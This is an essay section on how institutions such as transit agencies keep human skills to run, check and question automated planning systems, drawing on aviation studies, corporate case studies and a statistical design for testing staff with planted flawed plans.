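People who oversee a system can stay partly independent of it by doing some of the work themselves. Aviation has detailed guidance on this because pilots may have to take over from the autopilot with little warning.

### Practice without the software

*Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to airlines, encourages pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically for an entire departure and arrival. Some skills seem to need this practice more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues studied how prolonged use of automation affects pilots. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots' hand control and instrument scanning stayed strong even if they rarely practised, but that their thinking skills, such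 as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, weakened. If dispatchers are similar, they may remember how to move a trip between vans long after they have stopped keeping track of the whole day's plan.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand control. It tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that precision differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training. The groups also differed in rank and in whether they flew short or long routes, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Both studies compared pilots with different habits, so they don't show how much skill a rule requiring practice would preserve. They also concern the ability to work without automation more than the ability to question objectives, since pilots rarely need to ask whether landing safely is the right goal.

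Practice can be risky too. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA, recommended that airlines formally assess the dangers of practising on ordinary flights. A transit agency can avoid most of the risk by having schedulers rebuild a past day's routes by hand and compare them with the software's, since this wouldn't delay any vans. If two schedulers did this one day a month, it would take 24 working days a year in total.

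That exercise would mainly protect the schedulers' ability to work without the program and to check its results. To practise questioning the objective, they could list what the service should achieve without looking at the program's objective, then compare the two. Someone should warn them that their list is probably incomplete, since Bond and colleagues found that such warnings help.

### Simulators and redesign at an energy firm

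Amaya and Holweg's *Using algorithms to improve knowledge work* draws on 55 interviews at a multinational energy firm. One of the firm's algorithms took over the calibration of a small test fracture that engineers make in an offshore well before the main treatment. Nobody could explain its recommendations, and the engineers stopped learning how the settings affected the pressure in the well. They built a simulator where they could change the settings and watch what happened. An expert also approved or adjusted each calibration.

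The firm's maintenance department did nothing similar when an algorithm took over its weekly schedule, which had taken a person about four days to prepare. Workers admitted they didn't know how to make the schedule without a computer. Some worried about what would happen if the one person who ran the program left.

Amaya and Holweg did not test whether engineers who used the simulator became better at spotting bad calibrations. Those engineers could also see at a glance whether a calibration fitted by comparing two pressure curves. Most overseers lack such an easy check, including planners, who have no curve to show them that an objective is wrong.

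The firm's projects also suggest that introducing an algorithm can prompt people to question how they work. All four attempts to redesign a whole process around an algorithm improved performance, while only two of the four that replaced a single task did. The redesigns made staff ask why each step existed. For example, a team automating credit card applications asked why customers needed a physical card and let them use a digital one instead, which helped cut the wait from about 30 days to a couple. The drilling engineers eventually stopped making the test fracture a separate step.

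Redesign takes more effort because more people have to agree to it. The departments also chose their own approach, so the redesigned processes may already have been better suited to algorithms. The staff questioned individual steps, not the goals those steps served. Even so, a transit agency replacing its scheduling program has a good opportunity to reconsider its ride limits and pickup windows.

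### Training everyone and keeping control

Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations*, recommend that software carry out a task while people keep control of it, which means knowing what the task involves, keeping up the skills for it and being able to verify the results. Part of their evidence is the accounting firm's recovery. Every accountant, not just one key user, had to learn the basics. The firm wrote down the procedures for current staff and newcomers, and then automated only the repetitive parts.

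Dividing the work this way should protect the staff's ability to check the software and work without it, but the firm had divided the work in much the same way before, and its accountants had gradually given up control. A firm that wants its staff to stay in control has to make them exercise it, perhaps by having them take turns working through a few cases by hand and by testing what they remember.

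Automating only repetitive work may also erode expertise. Asatiani and colleagues cite an argument that people build expertise partly by doing detailed, repetitive tasks carefully. If so, newcomers should do some of those tasks by hand before they start using the software, even though this makes them slower at first.

Written instructions are easy to produce, but they help only if people use them. A telecommunications company that Asatiani and colleagues studied collected the rules and designs from its automation projects in a central store. Much of the material didn't fit what local offices needed, and the store never became a shared memory. The same may have happened to the federal paratransit manual. Asatiani and colleagues suggest employing people to adapt such knowledge to each office.

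Asatiani and colleagues also describe a company that protects computers from malicious software. Its rule-based program handles more than a million samples a day. Some of its staff correct the program's errors, while others look for threats that no rule yet covers. The second job is close to questioning capacity because it involves looking for what the program leaves out. But attackers keep exposing the company's outdated rules, and a transit agency has no attackers to expose a bad objective. Asatiani and colleagues based their recommendations on three case studies, and they did not compare firms that followed the recommendations with firms that didn't.

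### Someone who can solve the problem again

An institution can also employ someone to change the program's parameters, rerun it and compare the results. This mainly protects the ability to check the program's answers. It protects the ability to question objectives only if that person is also allowed to change the objective and the constraints, and has time to ask drivers and riders what to change.

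The best evidence comes from Minnesota, where researchers re-solved a day of paratransit routes and estimated savings of at least \$975,000 a year. If an in-house analyst cost \$150,000 a year, the agency would break even by achieving about 15% of that saving. An agency a tenth of the size would lose money even if it achieved a tenth of the full saving, or about \$97,500, so small agencies would do better to share an analyst.

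The analyst should have the agency's own trip data and a solver from a different supplier. Otherwise they may repeat the vendor's assumptions without noticing. An agency can require access to the data in its contract, since access is much easier to negotiate before signing than during a dispute.

### A formal say for workers and users

Giving workers and users a say is the most direct way to protect an institution's ability to question its objectives, because they often know what a plan leaves out even if they could not have made it themselves. Consulting randomly selected employees worked at Netherlands Railways, but that was one case, and a strike had given management a strong reason to listen.

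Consultation can work elsewhere only if it happens while managers can still change the plan. Louisville's route coordinators saw the new bus routes too late for that. Managers should also have to answer objections in writing.

Selecting panel members at random matters because people who lose from a change tend to complain more than people who would gain from it. If a new school timetable helps 30% of families and hurts another 30%, almost all the speakers at a public meeting might come from the families it hurts, while a random panel of 50 families would include about 15 from each group.

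The main drawback of consultation is the time it takes. If each of the 300 Dutch employees attended one two-day conference, that took 600 working days in total. Consultation also fails to reveal problems that nobody involved can feel, such as the flaw in Metro Mobility's contract.

### Making disagreement part of the job

Staff who see a problem may keep quiet if objecting could damage their careers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) tells the story of Zhao Gao, a chancellor in ancient China who brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer.

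Niu proposes that important AI-assisted decisions include a mandatory critique and a recorded ruling on it. Someone would then be assigned to object, so objections wouldn't depend on a person's courage. Niu also wants a safety team that is independent of the people optimizing the system and can block its release. The team would keep a record of the releases it delayed or blocked, so outsiders could see whether it ever used its power.

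These procedures make it easier to voice an objection, but people still need the knowledge to think of one. A critic who doesn't understand the service will write weak critiques, and managers may learn to ignore someone who has to object every time. Niu has not tested the proposals. In the paper's data on ten countries, publicly recorded AI failures became less likely as governments put more services online. Niu acknowledges that this could mean that fewer failures occurred or that fewer came to light.

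Niu accepts that disagreement slows work down and doubts that many private firms would choose it without regulation or conditions in public contracts. An institution could limit the delay by requiring critiques only when it changes an objective, a constraint or the system design. An agency that makes such changes twice a year has time to debate each one for a week, but not to debate every day's routes.

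### Planning for lost skills before switching a system off

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a protocol for organizations that withdraw an AI system. The steps include assessing whether staff have lost skills, retraining them, and naming an officer responsible for any remaining problems. The protocol mainly protects fallback capacity. The assessment might have shown the accounting firm that its staff couldn't do the work, but only if the firm had carried it out before removing the program. An organization that has to withdraw a system in a crisis won't have time to retrain people first, so it would be better to check every year whether staff could do the task without the system.

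Frimpong also warns that a system's assumptions can remain after the system is removed. For example, a transit agency might replace its scheduling program but keep judging dispatchers only by passengers per vehicle hour, which would leave the old objective in force. A review that covered performance targets as well as skills could catch this.

Frimpong has not tested the protocol either and expects few organizations to adopt it voluntarily, because they would be documenting their own failures. Regulators or large customers would have to require it and give some protection to people who report problems honestly.

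### Can outside auditors replace internal knowledge?

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

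An auditor who checks whether a company meets its own standards helps the company question those standards only if the auditor is also free to say that they are wrong or incomplete. Frimpong warns that audits become symbolic if nobody is accountable for acting on them.

Outside auditors can supply analytical skills that an institution lacks and compare it with other institutions. They may also be able to criticize its managers more easily than employees can, though a company can replace an auditor it doesn't like. But auditors depend on employees to explain what the records mean. The Minnesota researchers needed the agency's data and its administrator's help, and Louisville's auditors interviewed 101 people.

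Amaya and Holweg describe what can happen when that knowledge is missing. An outside audit firm trained a language program on the energy firm's audit reports to summarize risks for its directors. The program couldn't tell whether "cow" meant the animal or "Control of Work", a term the company used. Differences between how engineers and accountants wrote also caused problems. The summaries highlighted the wrong risks, and the company stopped the project. A human auditor could have asked what the term meant, as long as someone there still knew.

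The institution also needs enough knowledge to choose a good auditor, tell them what to examine and judge their report. An institution that has lost all its own expertise can't easily tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

### Testing staff with planted plans

To test whether any of these remedies works, an institution could mix some plans that have a wrong objective in with routine ones. Staff would review them all as usual, and the testers would withdraw the flawed plans before anyone used them. If staff catch 12 of 20 flawed plans, their detection rate is 60%. But luck has a large effect on a test this small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 81%.

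Suppose staff are getting worse by five percentage points a year. On average, they would catch 11 of 20 similar plans in the second year instead of 12. The standard error of the difference between two tests with $n$ planted plans each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true detection rates. With rates of 60% and 55% and 20 plans in each test, this is about 16 percentage points, or three times the decline. There is about a 44% chance that staff would do at least as well in the second test even though they had become worse at spotting bad objectives.

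To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level, each test needs about

$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

planted plans.

| Time between the two tests | True detection rate, before and after | Planted plans needed in each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60%, 55% | About 1,530 |
| 2 years | 60%, 50% | About 385 |
| 3 years | 60%, 45% | About 170 |
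| 5 years | 60%, 35% | About 60 |

An agency that planted only 20 bad plans a year and looked for a trend would need about seven years to have the same chance of detecting the decline. By then, its staff would be catching only a quarter of the bad plans.

These figures assume that the plans are equally hard each year and that catching one does not change the chance of catching another. The agency would need more plans if a few people reviewed them all or if many of the plans had the same fault. It should also count false alarms on the routine plans.

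Reviewing 1,530 planted plans at ten minutes each would take 255 hours, in addition to the time needed to write them. Fifty agencies could instead plant about 31 each and combine their results, which could reveal a general decline but not which agencies were responsible for it.

Bainbridge objected that deliberate faults would make operators stop trusting the system, and that objection applies here too. An agency could explain in advance that people had written the bad plans as a test. But staff would then probably be more alert than usual, so the test would measure their best performance.

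Even a test of 20 plans could show that staff miss most wrong objectives. If they caught only two, the confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 1% to 32%. The plans they missed would also be useful for training, especially if most of them left out the same thing. But someone has to write the wrong objectives, so the test can't show whether staff would notice a fault nobody has thought of.

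### When the capacity isn't worth its cost

Some institutions would spend more on these remedies than they could hope to save. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a bad objective is wasting 5% of an agency's budget, and that capable staff would catch and fix 60% of such problems. The expected saving is $0.20\times0.05\times0.60 = 0.6\%$ of the budget. An agency that spends \$2 million a year would save \$12,000, which wouldn't pay for a part-time analyst, while one that spends \$100 million would save \$600,000, enough for several specialists.

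This calculation leaves out harm to people, which can justify spending much more than the money saved. Such harm matters most when it is permanent or hard to see, as when an AI pursues the wrong goal in analyzing a drug trial. But if a warehouse program chooses boxes badly, the company wastes some cardboard and packing time and can change the objective the following week. The company has little reason to train people to pack without the program, though it should still ask its packers what annoys them, because that costs almost nothing.

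Fallback capacity may also not be worth keeping if another supplier could take over quickly. A small agency could give up scheduling by hand, share an analyst with its neighbors and still let riders comment on service changes.

Nor is there much point in paying for expertise that managers will ignore, as Louisville's school district largely did with its route coordinators.
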